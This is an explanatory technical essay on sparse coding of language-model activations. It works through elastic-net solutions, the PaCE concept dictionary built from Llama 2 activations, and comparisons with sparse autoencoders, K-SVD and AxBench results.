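# Sparse coding of language-model activations with the elastic net, and what clusters of concept directions show

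## Activations, concept directions and sparse codes

Sparse coding represents a signal as a weighted sum of a few parts chosen from a large set of candidates. Neuroscientists developed it in the 1990s to model vision. Researchers now apply it to the internal states of language models, hoping to identify which concepts a model represents as it processes text.

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Most current models are transformers, in which each layer uses the token's vector and those of other tokens to compute a change, then adds that change to the token's vector. The output of a layer is therefore a sum of all the changes so far (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021, *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*). This running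 sum is usually called the residual stream. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. It has 512 entries in Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M, two small models studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), and a few thousand in models with several billion parameters.

Looking at an activation's entries one at a time doesn't help much. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron (one entry of an inner layer's output) in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If concepts have an orderly place in the activation, it is probably not in the individual entries.

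### Concepts as directions

The best-known hint that directions can represent concepts comes from word vectors, an older technique that gives each word in the vocabulary one fixed vector. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues noticed that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". The difference between "woman" and "man" thus behaves like a step in a gender direction, and the same step works from more than one starting word.

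A concept direction is a vector of length 1 that researchers take to represent one concept. We can compare two directions with the dot product, which multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Because concept directions have length 1, their dot product equals their cosine.

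The linear representation hypothesis extends the idea from word vectors to whole networks. It holds that a model represents each concept by a fixed direction, and represents several concepts together by adding their directions, each multiplied by how strongly the concept is present. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) stress in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this is a substantial claim about networks. It requires only the last step, from the strength of the concept to the activation, to be linear. Working out whether a passage is about a court case, for example, can still take any amount of nonlinear computation. They expect linearity because networks do most of their computing with linear functions. A layer typically begins by taking dot products between its input and learned weight vectors, and each dot product depends only on the input's component along one fixed direction.

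A good deal of evidence supports the linear representation hypothesis. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found linear representations of place and time, and Marks and Tegmark, who found a direction that separates true statements from false ones across many topics. Experiments like these bear most directly on whether a linear function can read a concept off an activation, which *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) calls linear accessibility. The paper distinguishes this from linear representation, in which the activation is a weighted sum of concept directions.

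*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ over which representations count as the same. This difference matters when measuring angles. If we apply an invertible linear map to a set of word vectors, and its inverse before the next set of weights, the model still computes exactly what it did before, as Elhage and colleagues observe. But the map changes some of the cosines between directions unless it only rotates, reflects or uniformly rescales the space. A cosine between two concept directions therefore depends partly on the coordinates used to measure it. Some concepts also don't fit on one line. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes days of the week that lie around a loop.

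### More concepts than dimensions

A space of 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to one another, but a language model surely represents more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, it could do so by using directions that are almost at right angles, because a high-dimensional space holds vastly more of these. The concepts then interfere with one another, so when one is active, others look slightly active too. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that the number of storable features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if every feature must be linearly readable.

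Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in very small networks. They trained one network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it began to store more than two, with some overlap. Without the nonlinear output step, which filters out small amounts of noise, the network never stored more than two. They say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

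Superposition is useful only if few concepts are active at once, which is a separate assumption from linearity. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, state the two assumptions separately and try to test them. They used artificial data with a known number of active features to find a measure that recovers that number, then applied it to small models from the BERT, TinyStories and GPT families. The models' token vectors were much sparser by this measure than random draws from a standard Gaussian distribution, and all layers of four BERT models looked sparse as well. This is encouraging, but a standard Gaussian is a weak baseline because it has no preferred directions. Data with some other kind of structure might also look sparser than it.

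### Why a preference for few atoms is needed

A dictionary is a collection of concept directions, called atoms. An activation's code is the list of weights that rebuilds it from the atoms, and the code's support is the set of atoms with non-zero weights. A dictionary is overcomplete when it has more atoms than the space has dimensions, and the weights are then not unique.

For example, let a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.8) be three atoms of length 1 in a plane, and let the activation be (3, 4). The activation equals both 3a + 4b and 5c. More generally, weights of 3 − 0.6t on a, 4 − 0.8t on b and t on c give (3, 4) for any number t, so the activation alone does not determine the weights.

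To choose, one needs a measure of how large or how spread out the weights are. Three are standard. L0 counts the weights that are not zero. L1 adds up their absolute values. L2 is the ordinary length of the list of weights, the square root of the sum of their squares. Here are four of the infinitely many solutions:

| Weights on a, b, c | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 0 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 0, 0, 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
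| 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 3 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 6, 8, −5 | 3 | 19 | 11.2 |

Among all solutions, 5c alone has the smallest L0 and L1. The third row, which uses every atom, has the smallest L2. Both give the same activation, so the choice of measure determines whether the code uses only c or a little of every atom. The elastic net is a compromise between the two, since it penalises a mixture of L1 and the square of L2.

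The dot product of the activation with each atom does not show which concepts are present either. It is 3 for a, 4 for b and 5 for c, as if all three concepts were strongly present. This happens because c overlaps with both a and b, so one has to solve for all the weights together.

In a sparse code, most weights are zero. L0 measures this directly, but finding the code with the smallest L0 is NP-hard in general, and no known method does it efficiently for every large dictionary. L1 is the usual substitute because it is continuous and much easier to minimise. Minimising either measure can still give the wrong concepts. If the network had combined concept a at strength 3 with concept b at strength 4, the sparse answer, 5c, would rebuild the activation perfectly but list c instead of a and b.

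### From photographs to language models

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, looked for atoms that could rebuild small patches of nature photographs. Their method minimised the squared error of the rebuilt patch plus a penalty for spreading activity over many weights. It alternated between finding the best weights for each patch and adjusting the atoms to lower the average of this sum. The 192 resulting atoms were mostly short, oriented edges at various scales, much like the patterns that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to. Principal components analysis, the standard alternative, gives atoms at right angles to each other, most of which resemble no known cell. The method also recovered the parts of artificial images made from known parts. This check isn't possible with a language model, because nobody has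 a list of its true parts. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, examined the overcomplete case in more detail.

Arora, Li and colleagues applied the idea to word vectors in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016; journal version 2018). They argued that the vector of an ambiguous word is a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have had. To test this, they merged random pairs of words into invented ambiguous words, retrained the vectors, and compared the new vectors with the predicted sums. The cosine similarity was about 0.9 with ten such pairs. They then learned around 2,000 atoms in a 300-dimensional space and represented each word with at most five of them. For "tie", the atoms' nearest neighbours were words for clothing, sports seasons, match scores, electrical wiring and opera singers.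 The opera atom is a mistake, and they report that the last atom or two often are. Raising the limit above five tended to add atoms that matched no sense of the word.

By 2021 Yun and colleagues had applied the same approach to transformers. They learned one dictionary for all layers of a 12-layer BERT model, requiring every weight to be zero or positive. One atom represented "left" in the sense of departing. At the input its weight was no higher for the verb than for other uses of the word, but by layer 4 that weight alone identified the verb with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a BERT model trained specifically to label parts of speech. Their introductory example, taken from earlier work on word vectors, is less impressive. It splits "apple" into dessert, organism, fruit, mobile technology and "other", which has the largest weight,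 0.42.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE), which became popular in 2023, changes how the weights come about. Instead of searching for the best code for each activation, it trains a small network to produce the code in one pass:

1. The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and sets negative results to zero. What remains is the code.
2. The decoder multiplies each weight by its atom and adds up the products, which gives the rebuilt activation.
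3. Training adjusts both parts to minimise the squared error plus a constant times the L1 measure of the code. The language model itself stays fixed.

Cunningham and colleagues hold every atom at the same length during training. Otherwise the network could shrink the L1 penalty by making its atoms longer and its weights smaller, without making the code sparser. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations from a one-layer model and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 atoms for 512 neurons. They chose the autoencoder partly because it scales to that much data. They also worried that a more powerful search might be "too strong" and recover features that the language model itself cannot access. This concern applies to any method that solves a new optimisation problem for each activation, including the elastic net.

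Bricken and colleagues remain agnostic about whether a model really consists of such features or whether they are just a convenient description. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Priors in Time* that an SAE solves Olshausen and Field's problem under extra restrictions and treats the codes of successive tokens as independent. In the models they examined, the preceding 500 tokens predicted up to 80% of the variation in an activation.

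### Naming before or after

SAEs are one of two sorts of dictionary used in research today. Their atoms are learned from activations, and researchers name them afterwards. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe each atom from texts that activate it, then tested how well a language model could use the description to predict the atom's activity on other texts. For the first five atoms of one dictionary, the correlations between predicted and actual activity ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. The description "Legal terms and court case references" scored only 0.19, although it sounds precise.

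The alternative is to start with a list of concepts, find a direction for each, and keep the dictionary fixed. Each weight then corresponds to a named concept from the start. But the list may not match the directions the model uses, and anything it leaves out either stays unexplained or shows up as weight on the wrong atoms.

*PaCE* (Parsimonious Concept Engineering; Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach. It aims to stop a language model from producing toxic or false text without retraining it or damaging its command of language. Its dictionary has one concept direction for each of 40,000 common English words, extracted from the model's activations on texts about that word. For a given task, GPT-4 sorts the concepts into benign and undesirable. As the model runs, PaCE computes a sparse code for its activations with the elastic net, sets the weights of the undesirable concepts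 to zero and passes on the rest. Luo and colleagues also report that the directions form clusters with similar meanings.

They interpret each weight as the amount of its concept in the activation, but acknowledge that their directions are often linearly dependent, so infinitely many codes would fit. It is therefore unclear whether the weights can be trusted or mostly reflect the penalty that selected them. Directions for "cat" and "dog" may lie close together because the model organises what it knows by meaning, or because texts about cats and dogs contain many of the same words, so clusters might appear even if the model did not organise concepts by meaning.

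## Building a dictionary of concept directions

PaCE builds its dictionary once, before the model answers any questions. Luo and colleagues did this for the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2, an open language model from Meta. The procedure has six steps:

1. Take the 40,000 most frequent words in the Brown Corpus, a collection of American texts printed in 1961.
2. Have GPT-4 write about 30 short scenarios for each word, using facts retrieved from Wikipedia. One scenario for "loyal" is about standing by a best friend during a difficult time. This gives more than 1.2 million scenarios in all.
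3. Insert the word and one scenario into a fixed template, which tells the model to consider the word in the scenario and ends with "Answer:".
4. Run this prompt through the model and record the activation of its last token at one layer.
5. Subtract the activation for a scenario about a different word, and scale the difference to length 1. Repeat this for many pairs.
6. Apply principal components analysis to the word's differences and keep the first component, the direction along which they vary most. This is the word's atom.

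The extraction method comes from earlier work by Zou and colleagues. With 30 scenarios per word, each atom has about 36 million possible pairs, so they use only a sample.

Luo and colleagues extract one atom per word at each of 19 layers, so each layer has its own dictionary. Activations in the larger model have 5,120 dimensions, so the full word list would give almost eight atoms per dimension. Their experiments use only the 10,000 most frequent words, or about two atoms per dimension. They chose this size because their safety scores rose little between 9,000 and 10,000 atoms.

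### What the procedure builds in

The word list treats each written form as a separate concept. The published examples include both "seeing" and "Seeing", both "dinner" and "dinners", many first names, and "Autocoder", an early IBM programming language. An idea that takes a phrase to express, such as insider trading, has no atom unless someone adds one.

The directions may partly represent the concept word itself, because the template includes that word even when the scenario avoids it. Every prompt ends with the same token, so any difference between concepts at that token must come from earlier in the prompt. One scenario for "bias", for example, describes judging a person's intelligence by their accent and never mentions bias. The resulting direction could represent the idea of bias, or merely that the word "bias" appeared a few tokens earlier. To distinguish these possibilities, one could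 extract the direction again without the word in the template, or pair the word with scenarios written for other words. Luo and colleagues do not report either comparison. Removing the word from the template would not always be enough, because all eight scenarios they print for "six-inch" contain "six-inch".

Principal components analysis usually begins by subtracting the mean, which here could remove the concept. Suppose half of a word's differences are (0.8, 0.6) and the other half are (0.8, −0.6). The shared 0.8 is the concept's contribution. Without subtracting the mean, the first component is the first axis, which is the concept's direction. Subtracting the mean leaves (0, 0.6) and (0, −0.6), so the first component becomes the second axis, which is unrelated to the concept. Reversing the order of subtraction in a random half of the pairs avoids the problem, since the mean is then close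 to zero. The published description of PaCE leaves unclear whether the method subtracts the mean from the differences or reverses any of them.

The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, because if v is a solution, so is −v. The atom for "harmful" may therefore point away from harmful texts, in which case a negative weight means that the concept is present. This makes no difference when PaCE sets the weight to zero, but it matters to anyone who reads the weights as amounts. Flipping the atom whenever its dot product with the word's average difference is negative fixes the problem. Luo and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity and use absolute values when they compare atoms, so two atoms that point in opposite directions count as similar.

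### Words with several meanings

Using one atom per word also blends the word's senses. Scenarios for "kill" might include both murder and killing time, and the atom would then lie somewhere between the directions for those two senses.

Luo and colleagues reply that a large dictionary also has atoms with clearer meanings, such as "murder" and "spend". They argue that if the model represents the meaning of "killing time" correctly, its activation will lie closer to "spend" and "time" than to "kill", and sparse coding will select those atoms.

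The three atoms from the previous section show that the reply holds when a text uses one sense and the dictionary has a good atom for that sense. Let a = (1, 0) be "murder", b = (0, 1) be "spend" and c = (0.6, 0.8) be the blended atom for "kill". For the activation (0, 4), which is purely "spend", the code with the smallest L1 norm is 4b, with no weight on "kill". For the activation (3, 4), which contains both meanings, all the weight goes to "kill", as in the previous section.

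There is little evidence for this. Luo and colleagues offer the "killing time" example "for the sake of argument" and point out that PaCE generally does better than two simpler editing methods on measures of linguistic quality. But those measures cover fluency and general knowledge, which many things besides word senses could affect. They do not report a direct test, which would compare the weight on "kill" in harmless and violent sentences. They also list as a limitation that several vectors, or a small subspace, might represent a concept better than a single vector.

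### Other directions for a named concept

The simplest alternative is the difference of means, which is the average activation for texts that express the concept minus the average for texts that do not. The result has a definite sign and requires no principal components. It equals the concept's contribution if the two sets of texts differ only in the concept, but they usually differ in other ways too. For example, if the texts about courts are formal and the others are casual, the direction will mix law with formality.

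A linear probe is a classifier that learns a direction w from labelled examples. It takes the dot product of the activation with w and converts the result into a probability. Training adjusts w to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The probe can predict labels more accurately than the difference of means, but its direction can be a worse dictionary atom.

To see why, suppose a concept adds y to the first entry of an activation, while unrelated variation adds the same amount, s, to both entries. The activation is then (y + s, s). Subtracting the second entry from the first gives y, so a good probe points along (1, −1). If s has the same average in both sets of texts, the difference of means points along (1, 0), which is the direction the concept adds. A dictionary has to rebuild activations, so its atom for the concept should be (1, 0), even though (1, −1) is better for detecting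 the concept.

The elastic net can also be used in a probe. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), Dalvi and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict linguistic properties from a network's neurons, adding an elastic net penalty to the training loss. They then used the classifiers' weights to pick out the most important neurons. They expected to find both specialised neurons and groups of neurons that share a property, so a penalty that mixes L1 and L2 was a good fit.

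PaCE applies the same penalty to the weights on atoms, whereas Dalvi and colleagues apply it to the entries of a single direction. Their version makes sense only if individual neurons are meaningful. Rotating the activation space would not affect the accuracy of an unpenalised probe, but it could turn a direction with three non-zero entries into one with thousands.

One can also estimate a distribution of directions for each concept by training the probe many times on different samples of text and fitting a Gaussian to the resulting vectors. The average is more stable than any one probe, and the spread shows how uncertain the direction is. However, a Gaussian has only one centre, so separating two senses of a word would require two atoms.

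Another option is to remove noise with an SAE before computing the difference of means. One encodes each activation, keeps only the SAE atoms that distinguish texts about the concept from other texts, and rebuilds the activation from those. This discards unrelated variation, but also any part of the concept that the SAE failed to learn.

### Learning the whole dictionary from activations

All of these methods need a list of concepts, but SAEs and K-SVD do not. K-SVD is a dictionary-learning algorithm from 2006 that alternates between two steps. The first step finds a code for each activation by matching pursuit, which chooses the atom with the largest dot product, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats on the remainder until the code has k atoms. The second step updates each atom in turn. It collects the activations that use the atom, subtracts the other atoms' contributions, and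 replaces the atom with the direction that best fits the remainder.

K-SVD used to be too slow for language models. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) estimate in *DB-KSVD* that a standard implementation would need over 30 days to learn 4,096 atoms from 2.6 million activations. Their version, which processes the data in batches and updates many atoms at once, takes about 8 minutes.

They tested the dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, using six measures from SAEBench, a standard benchmark for SAEs. With 4,096 atoms, their method beat the basic SAE on almost every measure except how well a language model could describe the atoms. It was also generally competitive with newer kinds of SAE, except on that measure. Results for Pythia-160M were similar.

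Valentin and colleagues suggest that two such different methods may perform alike because both are close to the theoretical limit. That is possible, but both methods also assume that an activation is a sparse sum of fixed directions. If this assumption is wrong, it could limit both in the same way, largely regardless of how well they solve the problem.

A test on DINOv2-B, a vision model, gives a cleaner comparison of the atoms, because both dictionaries used matching pursuit to find the codes. With 32 atoms per image, the K-SVD dictionary explained 81.7% of the variance, compared with 79.4% for the SAE. But the SAE was better at isolating concepts, since a classifier that used a single atom to recognise a type of image was 93.2% accurate with the SAE's atoms and 89.3% accurate with K-SVD's.

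Learned dictionaries are also harder to extend. Valentin and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, assuming Gaussian weights and noise, the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as the square of the number of atoms. With PaCE or the difference of means, one can add a concept by writing a few dozen texts about it, without changing the existing atoms.

### How well the directions detect concepts

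*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many of these methods on the same task. It used 500 concept descriptions for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The descriptions came from labels that language models had given to SAE atoms. For each concept, the methods could learn from 144 texts, half of which expressed it, and then scored about 72 new texts.

The new texts included what Wu and colleagues call hard negatives, which use a word related to the concept but in another sense. They test for the confusion found in PaCE's "kill" atom. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept ranks above a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

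| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for detection and steering together | 0.938 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 |
| SAE atom chosen with the training texts | 0.917 |
| Word counts only | 0.914 |
| Linear artificial tomography (LAT) | 0.712 |
| SAE atom chosen by its existing label | 0.695 |
| First principal component of the positive texts | 0.652 |

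The top three methods do not differ significantly, so the difference of means, which only requires computing two averages, is as good as any other method here. It is also cheap to scale up. Wu and colleagues put the cost of generating training texts at about $0.008 per concept, so texts for PaCE's 40,000 words would cost roughly $320.

The word-count method never looks inside the model, yet it scores only 0.028 below the best method. This calls for some caution, because most of the task seems solvable from vocabulary alone. A detector could also do fairly well by telling two writers apart, since GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts that express the concept and the Gemma model under study wrote the ordinary negatives. The hard negatives limit this problem because GPT-4o-mini wrote them too, but the published averages do not separate them from the rest.

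LAT is the closest relative of PaCE's method, since it also takes the first principal component of normalised differences between activations. Its low score of 0.712 is a reason for caution about PaCE's atoms, but not an estimate of how well they would do. LAT forms its pairs at random, so about half of them contain two texts with the concept or two without it, and the difference between those texts has little to do with the concept. PaCE always pairs a concept with a different one and uses only the last token of a template. An arbitrary sign could also lower LAT's score, since a good direction pointing the wrong way scores near 0 unless someone flips it.

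The two SAE results differ only in how Wu and colleagues chose the atom. Choosing it by its existing label gave 0.695, while choosing the atom that best separated the training texts gave 0.917. Much of the poor performance therefore comes from choosing an unsuitable atom, and Wu and colleagues attribute part of it to shallow automatic labels. *AxBench* also ranks SAEs below the difference of means for steering, though *Steering LLMs?* (2026) replies that SAEs can beat simple baselines there.

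Real texts rarely express any given concept, so Wu and colleagues repeated the test with 3,600 extra negative texts, which reduced the share of positives to about 1%. The ranking of methods stayed much the same, but LAT and the principal component got substantially worse. This setting resembles a dictionary of 10,000 atoms, where almost every concept is absent from almost every text. Even a small false-alarm rate per atom would put many irrelevant concepts on the list.

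They also tried to fill gaps in a dictionary without collecting new texts, by fine-tuning a language model to produce a ReFT-r1 direction from only a description of the concept. For concepts it had not seen in training, these directions scored 0.945 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.965 for directions learned from examples. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the scores were 0.965 and 0.966.

### Checking a dictionary before using it

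The first check is whether each atom detects its concept in texts not used to make it. For PaCE, these texts should come from another writer and use another format. Some should express the concept without using its word, and others should use the word in a different sense. The atom should also detect the concept better than a method that only counts words. Luo and colleagues mostly judge their dictionary by how the model behaves after PaCE edits its activations and by whether neighbouring atoms have related meanings. Neither measure shows whether a particular atom, such as "corruption", responds to its concept.

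A dictionary should also cover a good part of the activation. Coverage should be measured by how much of the activation a small, fixed number of atoms can rebuild, compared with the same number from a random dictionary of equal size. Without a limit on the number of atoms, even 10,000 random directions can rebuild every activation perfectly, because they almost certainly span a space of 5,120 dimensions.

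PaCE's dictionary may not cover the activation space well. Before clustering the atoms of the 13-billion-parameter model, Luo and colleagues joined each word's 19 atoms into one long vector and found that 1,712 dimensions retained 95% of the total squared length. So, averaged over the layers, at least 95% of the atoms' squared length lies in a subspace with 1,712 of the 5,120 dimensions. Parts of an activation outside that subspace will be hard to rebuild with a few atoms. After editing, PaCE adds whatever the atoms miss back to the activation, partly because it may contain useful information such as grammar. This protects the model's language but also keeps any undesirable content that the atoms missed.

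Near-duplicate atoms make it hard to tell which concept a weight belongs to. To find them, one can compute each atom's largest absolute cosine with any other atom. Valentin and colleagues did a similar check, without the absolute value, and found a cluster of almost identical atoms in their 4,096-atom dictionaries. Learning the atoms in successive groups, each fitted to what the earlier groups had left unexplained, greatly reduced the overlap. Their larger dictionaries, with 16,384 atoms, had relatively little overlap even without this change.

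PaCE's word list includes pairs such as "supper" and "Supper", so duplicate atoms are likely. One can set a threshold for duplicates by splitting a word's scenarios in half, extracting an atom from each half, and taking the cosine between the two atoms. This cosine measures how much an atom varies when the concept stays the same. If the atoms for "supper" and "Supper" are as close to each other as two estimates of "supper", there is no reason in the data to keep both.

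## Solving for the weights with the elastic net

With a dictionary in place, the next task is to find the weights for each new activation. Let x be the activation, let d₁, d₂ and so on be the atoms, which all have length 1, and let w₁, w₂ and so on be their weights. Subtracting every weighted atom from x leaves the residual, r. Luo and colleagues choose the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

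½ × (length of r)² + α × (τ × L1 + (1 − τ)/2 × L2²)

L1 is again the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and L2² is the sum of their squares. α (alpha) sets how much the penalty counts relative to the error, and τ (tau), which lies between 0 and 1, divides the penalty between L1 and L2². The method is the lasso when τ is 1, because only L1 remains, and ridge regression when τ is 0, because only L2² remains.

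PaCE uses α = 0.05 and τ = 0.95. Most of the calculations below depend on two products: the threshold, ατ, and the ridge weight, α(1 − τ). In PaCE, these are 0.0475 and 0.0025.

Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, designed the penalty for statistical problems with far more predictors than observations, such as a leukaemia dataset with 7,129 genes and 72 samples. Genes in the same biological pathway tend to be active together, so Zou and Hastie wanted a method that would select the whole group once it had selected one member. In PaCE, the observations are the entries of the activation and the predictors are the atoms. The 13-billion-parameter model has 5,120 observations and 10,000 predictors.

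### How weights become zero

Start with a dictionary that has only one atom, d, and let p be its dot product with the activation. Since d has length 1, the sum to minimise works out as

½‖x‖² − pw + ½w² + ατ|w| + ½α(1 − τ)w²

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. For positive w, the slope of this curve is w − p + ατ + α(1 − τ)w, which is zero at

w = (p − ατ) / (1 + α(1 − τ))

This is positive only if p is greater than the threshold. If p lies between zero and the threshold, the sum grows as w moves away from zero in either direction, so the best weight is exactly zero. The same holds for negative p with the signs reversed. To get the best weight, we therefore move p towards zero by the threshold, stopping if it reaches zero, and divide the result by 1 plus the ridge weight. Statisticians call this soft-thresholding.

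With PaCE's settings, a dot product of 0.90 becomes a weight of 0.85 and a dot product of 0.04 becomes 0. Pure ridge regression with the same α would turn 0.04 into 0.038, because it penalizes the sum of squared weights, and removing a small weight barely reduces that sum. The L1 penalty falls at the same rate as a weight shrinks, however small the weight is, so it can reduce small weights to exactly 0.

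Both parts of the penalty also shrink the weights that stay nonzero. Zou and Hastie found that this double shrinking hurt predictions, and they called the uncorrected method the "naïve" elastic net. They fixed it by multiplying the resulting weights by 1 plus the ridge weight. In a simulation with 15 useful predictors and 25 useless ones, the median squared error was 45.9 for the naïve version and 34.5 for the rescaled one. PaCE uses the naïve version, but its correction factor would be only 1.0025, so leaving it out hardly matters.

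When the dictionary has many atoms, the same rule applies to each one, except that p is now the atom's dot product with the part of the activation that the other atoms leave unexplained. Because p depends on the other weights, a solver can use coordinate descent, which updates the weights one at a time by this rule and repeats until they stop changing.

At the solution, it is easier to work with the full residual, r. The rule then becomes a set of conditions:

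- If an atom has a positive weight w, its dot product with r is ατ + α(1 − τ)w.
- If an atom has a negative weight w, its dot product with r is −ατ + α(1 − τ)w.
- If an atom has zero weight, its dot product with r lies between −ατ and ατ.

The sum is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum, and any weights that meet these conditions at every atom are optimal. If the ridge weight is above zero, they are the only optimal weights.

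Duplicate atoms show why the squared term makes the answer unique. Suppose "supper" and "Supper" had the same atom and needed a total weight of 0.8. Giving 0.8 to one and nothing to the other rebuilds the activation just as well as giving 0.4 to each, and L1 is 0.8 either way, so the lasso doesn't determine the split. The sum of squares is 0.64 for the uneven split and 0.32 for the even one, so with even a tiny ridge weight, the best split is 0.4 each. Zou and Hastie prove that any strictly convex penalty gives identical atoms equal weights.

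They also show that adding the ridge term is equivalent to solving a lasso problem in which every atom has one extra coordinate of its own, where all other atoms and the activation are zero. The length of an atom along its extra coordinate is the square root of the ridge weight, which comes to 0.05 in PaCE. The extra coordinates make the atoms linearly independent, however much they overlapped before. They also remove a limit of the lasso, which selects no more predictors than there are observations. In PaCE that limit would be 5,120 atoms, but the elastic net could in principle use all 10,000.

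### "College" and "university"

Exact duplicates are an extreme case. For something more typical of a concept dictionary, suppose that the atoms for "college" and "university" have a cosine of 0.95, and that an activation of length 1 has a dot product of 0.90 with "college" and 0.85 with "university". These are invented numbers. Keeping α at 0.05 and changing τ gives the following weights:

| Method | Weight on "college" | Weight on "university" |
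|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Lasso (τ = 1) | 0.85 | 0 |
| PaCE (τ = 0.95) | 0.85 | 0 |
| Even mixture (τ = 0.5) | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Ridge (τ = 0) | 0.69 | 0.19 |

We can check the lasso result by starting with "college" alone, which gets a weight of 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. That accounts for 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.8075 of the dot product between the activation and "university", leaving 0.0425. This is below the threshold of 0.05, so "university" gets a weight of zero, even though its dot product with the activation is 0.85, almost as high as the 0.90 for "college".

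If we swap the two dot products, so that "university" has 0.90 and "college" has 0.85, the lasso moves the entire weight of 0.85 to "university". Anyone who read the code as a list of concepts would then report a different concept, although each dot product changed by only 0.05. PaCE's settings give the same switch. With τ = 0.5, the larger weight also moves to "university", but both atoms stay on the list.

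How much the ridge weight helps depends on how close the atoms are. If both weights are positive, subtracting the condition for one atom from the condition for the other gives

w₁ − w₂ = (p₁ − p₂) / (1 − ρ + α(1 − τ))

where p₁ and p₂ are the dot products with the activation and ρ (rho) is the cosine between the atoms. Here 1 − ρ is 0.05. With τ = 0.5 the ridge weight is 0.025, so the denominator rises from 0.05 to 0.075 and the difference between the weights falls by a third. PaCE's ridge weight raises it only to 0.0525, which reduces the difference by about 5%. To halve the difference, the ridge weight has to equal 1 − ρ, and for PaCE this happens only when the cosine is 0.9975.

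The same formula shows how abrupt the switch is. If the two dot products add up to 1.75, as they do here, the lasso gives weight to both atoms only when the dot products differ by less than 0.042. The limit is 0.045 for PaCE and 0.065 for τ = 0.5. If the cosine were 0.999, the lasso's limit would be below 0.001. A lasso code is therefore least stable for near-synonyms.

### The grouping effect

The grouping effect is the tendency to give similar weights to nearly parallel atoms. The formula above covers only a dictionary of two, but a bound holds for a dictionary of any size. Take two atoms whose weights have the same sign. Subtracting their conditions cancels the threshold and leaves

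α(1 − τ)(w₁ − w₂) = (d₁ − d₂) · r

The dot product on the right cannot exceed the length of d₁ − d₂ times the length of r. Because both atoms have length 1, the length of d₁ − d₂ is √(2(1 − ρ)). The residual cannot be longer than the activation, since setting all weights to zero would give ½‖x‖² and the optimal weights do at least as well. So the difference between the weights is at most

‖x‖ × √(2(1 − ρ)) / (α(1 − τ))

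This is Zou and Hastie's theorem in different notation. They omit the factor of ½ in front of the squared error, so their coefficient λ₂ on the squared weights equals the ridge weight here, and their L1 coefficient λ₁ is twice the threshold. Their predictors have mean zero, so their ρ is a correlation, but the proof requires only unit length and therefore also works when ρ is the cosine between atoms. The printed theorem divides the difference by the L1 norm of the response (the counterpart of x), while the proof divides by its ordinary length. The L1 norm is never smaller than the length, so the printed version is true but weaker. *Exploiting Covariate Similarity in Sparse Regression via the Pairwise Elastic Net* (Lorbert, Eis and colleagues, 2010) restates the theorem with the ordinary length.

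For "college" and "university", PaCE's settings give a bound of 126 on the difference between the weights, which is uninformative when the weights are below 1. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.1 would require a cosine of at least 0.99999997. The bound is a worst case, and the exact formula for two atoms requires much less similarity, but under both, PaCE's ridge weight barely groups a pair with a cosine of 0.95.

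It can still be useful in a large support. For example, no two of the atoms a, b and c from the first section have a cosine above 0.8, but c is exactly 0.6a + 0.8b, so we can add weight to c and subtract weight from a and b without changing the rebuilt activation. A support of several hundred atoms may contain many combinations that almost cancel like this, even if every pair looks distinct.

Suppose a weight change of length 1 along some such combination changes the rebuilt activation by only 0.01. Without a ridge term, and with the support fixed, a small error in the dot products along that combination is multiplied by 1/0.01², or 10,000. PaCE's ridge weight reduces this factor to 1/(0.0001 + 0.0025), or about 385. For "college" and "university", the factor drops only from 20 to 19. PaCE's ridge term is therefore better seen as protection against near-cancellation among many atoms than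 as a way to keep synonyms together.

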